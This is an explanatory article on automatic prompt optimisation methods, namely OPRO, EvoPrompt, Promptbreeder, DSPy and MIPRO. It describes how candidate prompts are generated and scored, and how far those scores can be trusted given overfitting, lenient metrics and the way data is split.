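# Automatic prompt optimisation (OPRO, EvoPrompt, DSPy, GEPA): how candidate prompts are scored and how far the scores can be trusted

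## What a prompt optimiser does and where its scores come from

Automatic prompt optimisation uses software to improve the instructions given to a large language model. A prompt is the text the model receives before it answers. It consists of the input, usually preceded by an instruction and sometimes by a few worked examples. A prompt optimiser starts from one version of the instruction, has a language model write others, tries each on example tasks and keeps the version that scores best. Researchers have built many such programs since 2022, and OPRO, EvoPrompt, DSPy and GEPA are among the best known.

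Suppose an online shop wants a language model, the target model, to sort customers' messages into four categories. Someone at the shop writes a first instruction, the seed prompt: "Sort this customer message into billing, delivery, returns or other." It is hard to know without trying it whether this instruction is enough for the target model, even though it would probably be enough for a new employee.

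### Why the wording matters

Small changes in wording can alter what a model does even when people see no change in meaning. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 100 short questions, each with an instruction to answer in an exact number of words, and used a program to count the words. When the instruction was "Answer using exactly N words", 49.5% of answers had the right length, compared with 28.9% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". The word "avoid" does not explain the drop, because "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" reached 46.9%. When the instruction asked for strictly formatted data instead of a word count, the version with "avoid" did best of the three tested. Five human readers also judged the word-count phrasings, and for each one, at least 90% of their judgements were that it required exactly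 N words.

Recent commercial models can be just as sensitive to the prompt. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a yes-or-no legal task where about half the right answers are yes. The model answered yes 98.7% of the time under a prompt with worked examples and 45.5% of the time under a simpler one. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested older models, changing only the character that separates one worked example from the next. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

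On some tasks, changing the prompt makes little difference. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models scored 97 to 99% on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, whether they got no prompt, an expert persona or a constrained format.

When wording matters, the best wording tends to depend on the input. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared phrasings on four models and found that a single phrasing is rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the interaction between phrasing and example. Results from two or three examples are therefore a poor guide to how a new instruction will do on the rest.

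Writing prompts by hand takes a lot of trial and error, which starts again with each new task, so people automate it. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) compares a language model to a computer that runs programs written in plain language, but in ways that people may not find intuitive, so the only way to measure an instruction is to run it. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds that models and the accepted advice about them keep changing, which leaves prompt writing an obstacle for ordinary users. A program can do the trial and error if it has examples to test prompts on and a way to score the results.

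### The loop

Staff at the shop have already sorted eighty old messages by hand. The optimiser runs the target model with the seed prompt on twenty of them, the training examples, and collects the mistakes. It then passes the seed prompt and the mistakes to the proposer, a language model asked to write better instructions. The proposer, which can be the same model as the target model, returns two candidate prompts.

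Candidate A: "Answer with one word only: billing, delivery, returns or other."

Candidate B: "Answer with one word only: billing, delivery, returns or other. If the customer wants to send something back or asks for a refund, answer returns."

Next the optimiser runs the seed prompt and both candidates on ten fresh messages, called the selection set. It scores each output with a metric, a rule that turns one output into a number. Here the metric gives 1 if the output exactly matches the category that the staff chose and 0 otherwise. The table uses made-up messages and results to show what the target model might answer. A cross marks an output that scores 0.

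| Message | Staff's category | Seed prompt | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where is my parcel? | delivery | delivery | delivery | delivery |
| 2. You charged my card twice. | billing | billing | billing | billing |
| 3. These shoes are too small. How do I send them back? | returns | returns | returns | returns |
| 4. Do you have a shop in Leeds? | other | Category: other ✗ | other | other |
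| 5. I sent the coat back two weeks ago. Where is my money? | returns | billing ✗ | billing ✗ | returns |
| 6. My invoice has the wrong name on it. | billing | billing | billing | billing |
| 7. The courier left the box in the rain and I don't want it now. | returns | delivery ✗ | delivery ✗ | returns |
| 8. Can I change the delivery date? | delivery | delivery | delivery | delivery |
| 9. I paid for next-day delivery and it took a week. Refund the fee. | billing | delivery ✗ | delivery ✗ | returns ✗ |
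| 10. Do you sell gift cards? | other | other | other | other |
| Score | | 6/10 | 7/10 | 9/10 |

Candidate B wins and replaces the seed prompt. The optimiser can now run B on the training examples, collect the remaining mistakes and repeat the process until the scores stop rising or the budget runs out. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical small run of at most three rounds with 100 to 300 examples, half for finding failures and half for choosing between prompts.

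*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) finds that optimisers that otherwise look very different share the same step of generating prompts and selecting among them. Much of the difference lies in what information is given to the model that proposes new prompts. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares systems that supply earlier prompts with their scores and others that also add a written reflection on what went wrong.

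The simplest version of the loop dates from Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a 2022 system by Zhou and colleagues. A language model read a few input-output pairs and proposed instructions that might have produced them, and APE selected the instruction that scored best on the target model. Zhou and colleagues left further rounds of rewriting off by default because the top instruction tended to stay the same.

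Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, write the goal as a formula that covers programs with any number of prompts. For a single prompt it comes to this:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(M(x;p),\,m)\big]\qquad\text{with at most } B \text{ rollouts}$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a customer's message, and $m$ is the information used to score the output, such as the staff's category. $M(x;p)$ is the target model's output for that input under the prompt $p$, and $\mu$ is the metric, which gives a score between 0 and 1. $\mathcal{T}$ is the task distribution, which here means all the messages the shop might receive, in the proportions in which they arrive. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution, and $p^{*}$ is the prompt with the highest average score. A rollout is one run of the system on one example, including the scoring, and $B$ is the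 maximum number of rollouts the user allows.

Nobody can compute that average, because most of the messages have yet to arrive. The optimiser works instead with the average over the $n$ examples of the selection set:

$$\hat{S}(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu(M(x_i;p),\,m_i)$$

Candidate B scores 9/10 on the ten messages. This estimate can mislead if those messages are unlike the thousands to come, or if the metric is a poor measure of what the shop cares about.

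Larger selection sets help with the former but cost more money. The table above took thirty rollouts for only two candidates. In Chen's runs on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, each new candidate took one model call to write and fifty rollouts to score. Chen's selection sets across six benchmarks held 15 to 50 examples.

### Four sources of score

The shop's metric compares each output with a reference answer. Every example therefore needs a correct answer, which is easy to supply for sorting messages but much harder for tasks such as writing replies to them. The strictest metrics of this kind require an exact match, while looser ones count the words that the output shares with the reference.

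String-match scoring can miss a right answer in an unexpected form. The seed prompt lost a point on message 4 because the target model wrote "Category: other", which any employee would accept. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring of this kind accounts for much of the sensitivity to wording that researchers have reported. They ran seven models under twelve phrasings of each task. On a multiple-choice science test, the scores of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% when scoring used only the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options. When a second language model compared the written answers with the reference, the standard deviation across phrasings fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Rule-based scores were about as steady as the second model's on mathematics problems, where the matching program could recognise equivalent expressions.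 These results do not undermine the word-count experiment, because the length of the answer was itself the requirement there.

A programmatic check uses code to test a property of the output, such as whether a generated program passes its unit tests (short programs that run the code and check the results), whether a text is valid JSON, or whether a reply contains a required word. It needs no reference answer, but someone must be able to write the requirement as code, and the check measures only what that code covers. If the shop checked only that the output is one of the four permitted words, the seed prompt would get 9/10 and both candidates 10/10, so the shop would have no reason to prefer B. A prompt that made the model answer "billing" to everything would also get 10/10. The details of the code matter too. The program that Zhan and colleagues used splits the whole visible output at spaces,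 including headings, so it fails a good eight-word answer with a title above it and passes eight words of nonsense.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades an output or chooses between two. It needs its own prompt, one or more extra model calls per rollout and, in some set-ups, a reference answer. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and asked it whether the two answers meant the same. At the shop, a judge like this should accept "Category: other", which would raise the seed prompt's score to 7/10, level with candidate A, because A's apparent gain came entirely from format. That gain would still matter if the shop's other software needed a bare category name, but not if staff read the output.

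Judges can also work without reference answers. *REprompt* (2026) mentions an optimiser that chooses between prompts only by having a judge compare their outputs in pairs. This allows prompts to be optimised for tasks with no single right answer, such as summaries or replies to complaints. But without a reference answer, the judge has to decide whether message 9 is about billing or delivery, and it may decide differently from the staff. LLM judges also have measurable biases, for instance towards longer answers.

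When quality means that customers or staff are satisfied, human ratings come closest to measuring what the shop wants. But they take people, time and money, and an optimiser needs a great many scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) starts from the problem that a team can often score every response automatically, but cost limits how many responses people can assess.

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, reduce the burden by asking a user only which of two outputs is better, on the view that people make such choices more reliably than they give numbers. They treat each choice as noisy. If $u(p)$ is the hidden quality of a prompt, the chance that the user prefers the output of $p_1$ to that of $p_2$ is

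$$P(p_1\succ p_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(p_1)-u(p_2))}}$$

In their tests on 30 instruction-writing tasks, they simulated the user and treated each prompt's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, as its hidden quality. Under this setup, a prompt with 90% accuracy beats one with 60% in only about 57% of comparisons, so a single choice gives little information. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a system that updates a judge's prompt as feedback comes in, but its experiments also replaced real feedback with existing dataset labels. It lists sparsity, delay, noise, disagreement and cost among the problems with real feedback that its experiments leave out.

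### Training, selection and held-out examples

The optimiser used twenty of the shop's eighty messages to find mistakes and another ten to choose between prompts. The other fifty are the held-out set, used only to measure the result.

Training and selection examples have to be different because the proposer reads the training examples. If it had read the ten selection messages with their categories, it could have written a prompt that lists them, such as "other" for a question about gift cards and "billing" for a wrong name on an invoice. That prompt would score 10/10 but might sort new messages no better than the seed prompt.

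The selection set cannot also serve as the held-out set, even if the proposer never reads it. The optimiser picked candidate B because B did well on those ten messages, and with so few messages some of that success may be luck. Suppose the shop now runs both prompts on the fifty held-out messages, and the seed prompt gets 31 right while B gets 39. Several of those fifty customers want a refund for a double charge, and B's new rule sends them to returns. B is still better by 16 percentage points, but its gain on the selection set was 30 points. The overstatement is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on the held-out set, which here is 14 points.

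Optimisers and the tools built around them split their examples in different ways. Agrawal and colleagues divide the examples available for optimisation in two, using one part to give the proposer feedback and the other to select prompts, and measure the outcome on separate test questions. *CALICO* (2026), a text-labelling tool that offers several optimisers, runs the initial and optimised prompts on the held-out examples only once, after optimisation has finished.

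It is easy to let test scores influence the choice of prompt by accident. For the six benchmarks mentioned above, Chen chose the final prompt on selection scores alone. But in experiments that repeated the tests of an earlier optimiser, StablePrompt, Chen kept that system's reporting rule, which takes the five prompts with the best training scores and reports the best test score among them. This rule uses the test examples to help pick the winner, and Chen acknowledges that the resulting figures are optimistic.

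## OPRO and EvoPrompt: writing new prompts from the scores of old ones

APE wrote one batch of instructions, scored them and by default stopped there. In September 2023 two groups published optimisers that run for many rounds, using the scores from one round to decide what the proposer reads in the next. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University adapted two older evolutionary algorithms in *EvoPrompt*. Later work on prompt optimisation builds on these two designs. Both papers used models from 2022 and 2023, such as PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, so the gains they report are a poor guide to how much current models would improve.

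### One step of OPRO

The proposer in OPRO works from a text called the meta-prompt. In the version for GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems, the meta-prompt opens with earlier instructions and their scores in ascending order, such as "Let's figure it out!" with 61 and "Let's solve the problem." with 63. Three sample problems follow, each with its correct answer and a marker showing where the new instruction will go. The text ends with a request for an instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

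One step then runs as follows:

1. The program sends the meta-prompt to the proposer eight times, with enough randomness in the sampling to get different instructions back.
2. The target model answers a fixed sample of training problems under each new instruction, and the program works out the percentage it gets right.
3. The program adds the new instructions and their scores to the list, sorts it again and keeps the best twenty. An instruction that scores 71 would go below the one with 63, closer to the end of the list.
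4. The program draws three sample problems at random for the next meta-prompt, and the next step begins.

The table shows some of the instructions that raised the score in one run by Yang and colleagues.

| Step | Instruction | Accuracy on the training sample |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Let's solve the problem. | 60.5% |
| 2 | Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together. | 63.2% |
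| 4 | Let's break it down! | 71.3% |
| 5 | Let's calculate our way to the solution! | 73.9% |
| 6 | Let's do the math! | 78.2% |
| 107 | Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2% |

The training sample held 3.5% of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, or about 260. Scoring eight instructions therefore takes about 2,100 rollouts per step, and the default run of 200 steps takes more than 400,000. Most of the improvement in this run came in the first six steps, which used roughly 12,500 rollouts.

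To test whether the feedback matters, Yang and colleagues also had the proposer write fifty instructions in one go. It saw sample problems as usual, but the only earlier instruction it saw was the seed prompt with its score. None of the fifty beat the seed prompt, which got 60.8% on the test problems. With feedback, OPRO found "Let's do the math!", which got 76.3%. In other experiments, results got worse when the meta-prompt left out the scores or the sample problems, or listed the best instructions first instead of last. Yang and colleagues suggest that the proposer's output depends most on what comes near the end of the meta-prompt.

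### What OPRO gained

The target model in the run above was the pre-trained version of PaLM 2-L, a Google model trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. OPRO put each instruction at the start of the answer, as if the model had already begun to write it. According to the meta-prompt, an output is correct only if it is the same as the given output. Since the target model writes out its working, code also has to extract the final number, and faults in such matching rules can mislead an optimiser.

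On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" scored 80.2%, against 71.8% for "Let's think step by step", the best-known handwritten instruction of the time. The "deep breath" instruction came from a version of PaLM 2-L trained to follow instructions. The best instruction from the pre-trained version was "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%, while GPT-3.5's best scored 78.5% and GPT-4's 74.5%. For each pairing of models, Yang and colleagues list the instruction with the highest test accuracy, so the test scores helped decide which instruction was reported. With so many problems, that selection can hardly explain a lead of 8.4 points. The "deep breath" instruction also beat "Let's think step by step" on two other sets of mathematics problems not used in the search, by 95.3% to 85.7% on MultiArith and by 54.3% to 44.9% on AQuA.

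The gains were much smaller with text-bison, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. The best prompt scored 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for "Let's think step by step" and 65.6% for an instruction that APE had found. Two of the four proposers produced nothing better than "Let's think step by step".

BIG-Bench Hard has 23 difficult tasks, from sorting words to spotting sarcasm, with up to 250 examples each. Yang and colleagues scored instructions on a fifth of each task's examples, about 50 for most tasks, and kept the rest for testing. The search started from an empty prompt. OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 of the 23 tasks with PaLM 2-L as the target model, and on 15 with text-bison.

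The largest margin, 50 points, is due in large part to a weak baseline. On a task of sorting words alphabetically, PaLM 2-L got 54.5% of the test examples right with OPRO's instruction, "Alphabetical order of given words:", and 4.5% with "Let's think step by step". With no instruction, it got 22.5%.

An instruction can score highly without making sense to a reader. For a task about a table of penguins, the winning instruction was "Here is my new text:", which looks like the proposer's introduction to an instruction it never wrote. It scored 86.2% on the tuning examples and 71.8% on the test examples, compared with 72.4% and 69.2% for the empty prompt. For a task about closing brackets, the winning instruction for text-bison was a pair of curly brackets.

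Similar wordings can also score very differently. On the GSM8K test problems, PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." An instruction that combines the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", scored only 49.4%. Chance cannot explain differences this large on 1,319 problems. The search is unstable because a small edit to a good instruction can sharply lower its score. Yang and colleagues give this instability as a reason for trying several new instructions at every step.

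### Overfitting in OPRO

OPRO has no separate selection set by default. The examples that score the instructions also supply the sample problems in the meta-prompt, so the proposer's input includes some of them. Yang and colleagues report that training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy. They argue that this does little harm if every instruction overfits to a similar extent, because the one with the best training score will still be the best on new examples. In two experiments with a separate validation set, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy. To reduce overfitting, they suggest larger training sets and fewer steps.

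The results for individual tasks show where this argument can fail. In one task, the model must work out who holds which object after a series of swaps among seven people. The winning instruction for PaLM 2-L began "Claire has the blue ball, Gertrude has the black ball", which cannot help with most of these puzzles. It raised accuracy on the tuning examples from 14% to 32%, but lowered it on the test examples from 23.5% to 16.5%. The tuning scores therefore overstated the change in accuracy by 25 points and ranked the two prompts in the wrong order. "Let's think step by step" would have scored 61.5%.

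This is an extreme case, but some overstatement is normal. In the published figures for PaLM 2-L, the average gain over the empty prompt across all 23 tasks was about 27 points on the tuning examples and about 18 on the test examples. About a third of the gain disappeared on new examples, though the rest was still large.

### Small models as proposers

The proposers in these experiments were among the largest models of their day. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) tested whether smaller models could also serve as proposers. It ran OPRO on GSM8K for 100 steps, with each model as both proposer and target.

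| Model | "Let's think step by step" | The same with two worked examples | OPRO's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-7b | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| LLaMa-2-13b | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| LLaMa-2-70b | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% |

OPRO helped Gemini-Pro, the only large model, and LLaMa-2-7b, the weakest of the small ones. On the other three small models, it did worse than the handwritten prompt "Let's think step by step". OPRO produced the same instruction for LLaMa-2-7b and LLaMa-2-70b, "The correlation is present", which has no obvious link to arithmetic. Compared with the handwritten prompt, this instruction scored 5.6 points higher on LLaMa-2-7b and 11.4 points lower on LLaMa-2-70b.

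Each model both wrote the instructions and followed them, so these results alone cannot show whether the small models wrote poor instructions or responded poorly to good ones. Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that they wrote poor instructions. When GPT-3.5 proposed the prompts for LLaMa-2-13b, OPRO scored 42.9% on four BIG-Bench Hard tasks, against 40.3% for "Let's think step by step". These tasks differ from the earlier ones, so the comparison is only suggestive.

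Zhang and colleagues also varied the wording of the request to the proposer by having ChatGPT write three variants. Across the original and the variants, the accuracy of the instruction that LLaMa-2-13b found ranged from 10.4% to 31.2%. The variants also listed different sample instructions, so wording may not be the only cause. Even so, someone who uses OPRO with a small model may still have to tune the request to the proposer by hand.

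### EvoPrompt's genetic algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of solutions, makes new ones by combining and altering the old, and discards those with the lowest scores, known as fitness. Conventional versions alter each element of a solution separately, which would soon turn a sentence into nonsense. Guo and colleagues therefore ask a language model to do the combining and altering, so that the result still reads as an instruction. They start with ten prompts, some written by people and others by a language model.

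The first version of EvoPrompt follows the genetic algorithm. It picks two parents at random, with better odds for prompts that score higher. In a population of $N$ prompts, the chance of picking prompt $p_i$, which scores $s_i$ on the selection set, is

$$P(p_i)=\frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j}$$

The preference for higher-scoring prompts is mild. If four prompts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the best has a 30% chance of being selected and the worst has a 20% chance.

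Suppose the online shop's population includes these two prompts, and the program picks them as parents:

- Parent 1: "Sort this customer message into billing, delivery, returns or other."
- Parent 2: "Decide what the customer wants us to do. Reply with one category."

The proposer first crosses them, taking something from each: "Decide what the customer wants us to do, then sort the message into billing, delivery, returns or other." It then mutates the result by changing some of the wording: "Work out what the customer is asking for, then file the message under billing, delivery, returns or other." The program makes ten new prompts this way, scores them, and keeps the best ten from these and the ten it already had. After ten rounds it returns the highest-scoring prompt.

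Choosing parent prompts by score matters little. When Guo and colleagues picked parents at random, accuracy on SST-5, a task of sorting film reviews into five grades, fell from 49.9% to 48.7%, and results on a simplification task barely changed. Most of the benefit seems to come from scoring the new prompts and dropping the weak ones.

### EvoPrompt's differential evolution

The second version follows differential evolution, an algorithm designed for lists of numbers. To challenge an existing solution $x$, the algorithm takes two others, $b$ and $c$, and adds a multiple of the difference between them to a third, $a$:

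$$y=a+F(b-c)$$

The number $F$ sets the size of the change. The algorithm then builds a trial solution by taking some entries from $x$ and the rest from $y$, and the trial replaces $x$ if it scores better than $x$.

EvoPrompt does the same with phrases. Suppose it draws these two prompts from the shop's population:

- Prompt 1: "Read the message and name the main complaint: billing, delivery, returns or other."
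- Prompt 2: "Read the message and name the right department: billing, delivery, returns or other."

The proposer goes through four steps:

1. It finds what differs between the two prompts, here "the main complaint" and "the right department".
2. It alters only those parts, for instance to "what the customer wants most" and "the team that should reply".
3. It works the altered parts into the best prompt so far. If that is "Answer with one word only: billing, delivery, returns or other", the result might be "Answer with one word only, naming the team that should reply: billing, delivery, returns or other."
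4. It crosses the result with the prompt that is up for replacement. If that is the shop's seed prompt, the outcome might be "Sort this customer message by the team that should reply. Answer with one word only: billing, delivery, returns or other."

The program scores the new prompt and replaces the old one only if the new one is better. It repeats this for every prompt in the population.

Guo and colleagues leave the shared parts alone because text that several surviving prompts have in common has probably helped them survive. On Subj, a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 69.9% when the proposer could alter everything. Using a random prompt instead of the best one in step 3 lowered accuracy by about as much. On simplification, each change lowered the score by less than half a point.

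### EvoPrompt's results on 31 datasets

Of the 31 datasets, seven are for classification, one is for summarisation, one is for simplification and 22 are from BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-3.5 generated the candidate prompts for all of them. The selection sets held 200 examples for classification, 100 for summarisation and simplification, and 50 for each BIG-Bench Hard task. A classification run therefore took about 20,000 rollouts, a small fraction of what OPRO's default settings require.

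EvoPrompt scored classification prompts by accuracy. For simplification it used SARI, which compares the words the model added, kept and deleted with what human editors did. For summarisation it used ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Guo and colleagues report three versions of ROUGE, based on single words, pairs of words and the longest shared sequence, but don't specify which one they used to select prompts. The table gives the single-word version.

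| Task and metric | Target model | Handwritten prompt | APE | Genetic algorithm | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, average accuracy | Alpaca-7b | 71.1 | 73.8 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| Simplification, SARI | Alpaca-7b | 43.0 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 46.2 |
| Simplification, SARI | GPT-3.5 | 43.8 | 46.7 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Summarisation, ROUGE-1 | Alpaca-7b | 35.9 | 35.4 | 38.5 | 39.5 |
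| Summarisation, ROUGE-1 | GPT-3.5 | 44.0 | 43.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 |

The gains behind the classification average were very uneven. On Subj, the handwritten prompt scored 49.8%, about chance, and differential evolution raised this to 75.6%. On a set of customer reviews, accuracy stayed at 91.4%. On simplification, the lead over APE was less than one point.

On BIG-Bench Hard, where every prompt came with three worked examples, the genetic algorithm beat "Let's think step by step" by 2.5 points on average and differential evolution beat it by 3.5, with a maximum gain of 25 points on one task. These figures are probably a little too high. Guo and colleagues drew the fifty selection examples from the test set, and the published scores suggest that they did not remove them before testing. For example, the score on a task about the order of adjectives is 81.2%, which is 203 out of 250 but not a whole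 number out of the 200 that would have remained. If a winning prompt scored ten points higher on those fifty examples than on new ones, the overlap would add two points to its score, which is most of the average gain. They also report only one run per method for GPT-3.5, because of the cost.

Some of EvoPrompt's best prompts are as odd as OPRO's. The best prompt for SST-5 starts "Have your friend evaluate the movie they had just seen". For a task about funny misspellings of film titles and artists' names, the best prompt was "Break down a math task into smaller sections and solve each one." Such prompts can survive because EvoPrompt selects prompts only by score, and the proposer gets no task examples that could show that a prompt is off topic.

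Yang and colleagues consider this lack of examples EvoPrompt's main weakness. In their comparison on GSM8K, OPRO improved steadily while both versions of EvoPrompt made the prompts worse. But they started EvoPrompt from only two generic sentences, "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer.", which gave it little to recombine. Guo and colleagues start from ten prompts, which are suited to the type of task for classification, summarisation and simplification, though the BIG-Bench Hard tasks all share one general set. When Yang and colleagues started EvoPrompt from two task-specific sentences on a sports task, its differential evolution version found better prompts, though it improved less steadily than OPRO.

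### Promptbreeder

EvoPrompt's instructions for crossing and mutating prompts never change. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) lets such instructions evolve too. Each member of its population pairs its task prompts with a mutation prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." The proposer receives the mutation prompt and a task prompt, and writes a new task prompt. Occasionally, the proposer also rewrites the mutation prompt, following a fixed request to summarise and improve it. Members compete in pairs, and a mutated copy of the winner replaces the loser.

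A task prompt's fitness is its performance on 100 random questions from the training set. Mutation prompts are not scored directly, and survive only if the task prompts they are paired with do well. Drawing new questions each time makes it harder for a prompt to win by suiting one particular sample, as it can in OPRO, but a prompt may also win because its questions were easier.

Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, compared with 80.2% for OPRO. The conditions were not quite equal, because Promptbreeder applies two prompts in sequence and so calls the target model twice per question. Promptbreeder's winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". On a hate speech task, two long evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line handwritten instruction.

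### What the proposer learns from a score

The only feedback the proposer can receive on an earlier prompt in these systems is its score. OPRO lists the scores for the proposer, while EvoPrompt uses them to choose which prompts the proposer reads but does not show them to it. Fernando and colleagues left the scores out after early trials in which the model did not seem to understand them and copied prompts already on the list. But OPRO got better results when the scores were visible. Because these findings conflict and the two groups used different meta-prompts, it remains unclear how well a proposer of that generation could use the scores.

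Scores alone don't show what went wrong, however well the proposer interprets them. In the shop example, candidate A scored 7/10, and all three of its mistakes were on messages from customers who wanted to return something or get a refund. A proposer given only the score has nothing to indicate that a rule about refunds might help.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tried replacing the random sample problems in OPRO's meta-prompt with ones that the target model had got wrong, and the results were about the same. They concluded that the proposer could not work out the cause of an error from the error alone, and suggested trying richer feedback next. Tang and colleagues added a written reflection on the failures in each of fifteen set-ups with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the proposer. Accuracy fell slightly in all of them, but such reflection later became central to GEPA's design.

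## DSPy and MIPROv2: tuning a whole program against a metric its author writes

OPRO and EvoPrompt improve one prompt at a time. Many applications make several calls to a language model, each with its own prompt, and usually nobody has correct answers for the steps in between. DSPy is a Python framework for writing such programs and tuning their prompts. It includes about a dozen optimisers, which work on the same programs. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the framework. According to the project's home page, *Program, don't prompt, your LLMs*, it now has more than 7.5 million downloads a month.

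### Signatures, modules and compiling

A DSPy programmer starts with a signature instead of a prompt. A signature names the inputs and outputs of one step and can include an instruction. For the online shop's sorting task, it could be `message -> category`. DSPy expands this into the seed prompt, "Given the fields 'message', produce the fields 'category'".

A module carries out a signature by building the prompt, calling the language model and reading the output fields from the response. The simplest module, Predict, prompts for the output directly. ChainOfThought adds a reasoning field before the output, so a programmer can switch between the two by changing one word of code.

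Khattab and colleagues wrote a program with two modules for HotpotQA, whose questions usually need facts from two Wikipedia articles. It works like this:

1. The query module, `context, question -> search_query`, writes a search query. The context is empty at this point.
2. A search tool finds three passages, and the program adds them to the context.
3. The query module writes a second query with those passages in view, and the search adds three more.
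4. The answer module, `context, question -> answer`, reads everything and answers.

Compiling a program means running an optimiser that takes the program, some training examples and a metric, and returns the same program with better prompts. The training examples for HotpotQA need only a question and a final answer, so nobody has to write example search queries. If the programmer changes the program or the target model, they can compile it again instead of rewriting each prompt.

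### How demonstrations get into the prompt

DSPy's first optimisers concentrated on demonstrations, the worked examples that a prompt can include. The basic one, BootstrapFewShot, produces them by running the program:

1. It runs the program on a training example and records the inputs and outputs of every module. This record is a trace.
2. The metric scores the final output.
3. If the output passes, the optimiser stores each module's inputs and outputs as a demonstration for that module. If not, it discards the trace.
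4. It moves on to the next example until it has enough demonstrations, by default four per module. It can then add ordinary training examples to bring the total to sixteen.

One HotpotQA question asks for the birth year of the author of a documentary series about the Victorians. In a trace that passed the metric, the query module wrote "Jeremy Paxman birth year" as its second query. DSPy then added that query to the module's prompt as a demonstration of how to follow up on a first search. Using GPT-3.5, the program answered 39.6% of test questions correctly with demonstrations chosen this way and 31.2% with random question-answer pairs.

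This method assumes that a good final output comes from good intermediate steps. In *DSPy Assertions*, Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023) found that some traces with the right final answer had wrong intermediate outputs, which then became demonstrations. For instance, a model can answer correctly from its training after a useless search, and the useless query then goes into the prompt. Singhvi and colleagues let programmers add checks on intermediate steps, such as a rule that each query must differ from earlier ones. When a check fails, the program retries that step.

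A lenient metric also lets through wrong final outputs. Suppose the shop's metric checks only that the output is one of the four permitted categories. If the target model sorts the message about the box left in the rain under delivery, although the staff chose returns, the output still passes. The optimiser then adds the message and its wrong category to the prompt as an example, and the target model may imitate the mistake.

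A lenient metric sometimes raises the score. On GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, Khattab and colleagues used a metric that read only the final number in the answer. They compiled a program with no separate field for reasoning, and the resulting demonstrations put the whole calculation in the answer field. After two rounds of compiling, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the test problems rose from 25.2% to 61.7%, presumably because the model now worked through each problem before giving a number. But software that expected only a number in that field could no longer use the output.

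DSPy's guide to these optimisers, *BootstrapFewShot family*, says that a stricter metric yields fewer but better demonstrations. It also warns against metrics whose results vary from run to run, as an LLM judge's can. With such a metric, a bad trace needs to pass only once to become a demonstration.

### MIPRO step by step

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced MIPRO, which tunes the instructions and demonstrations of all modules together. DSPy now includes a revised version, MIPROv2. Both follow the same basic steps:

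1. **Gather demonstrations.** The optimiser runs the program on training examples, keeps the traces that pass the metric, and builds several alternative sets of demonstrations for each module.
2. **Write instructions.** The proposer reads a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code and some of the demonstrations. It also gets a random tip, such as to be creative or to give the target model a persona. It then writes several instructions for each module.
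3. **Try a combination.** The optimiser picks one instruction and one set of demonstrations for every module and scores the whole program on a mini-batch, a small random sample of examples.
4. **Update the surrogate.** The surrogate is a statistical model that predicts which combinations will score well. The optimiser adds the new result to it and uses it to pick the next combination.
5. **Check the leaders.** At intervals, the optimiser takes the combination with the best average so far and scores it on all the examples. At the end it returns the one with the highest full score, a figure that tends to flatter the winner.

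MIPRO scored combinations on the training examples, while MIPROv2 scores them on a separate selection set. According to DSPy's reference page, MIPROv2 uses mini-batches of 35 examples by default and runs a full evaluation every five trials.

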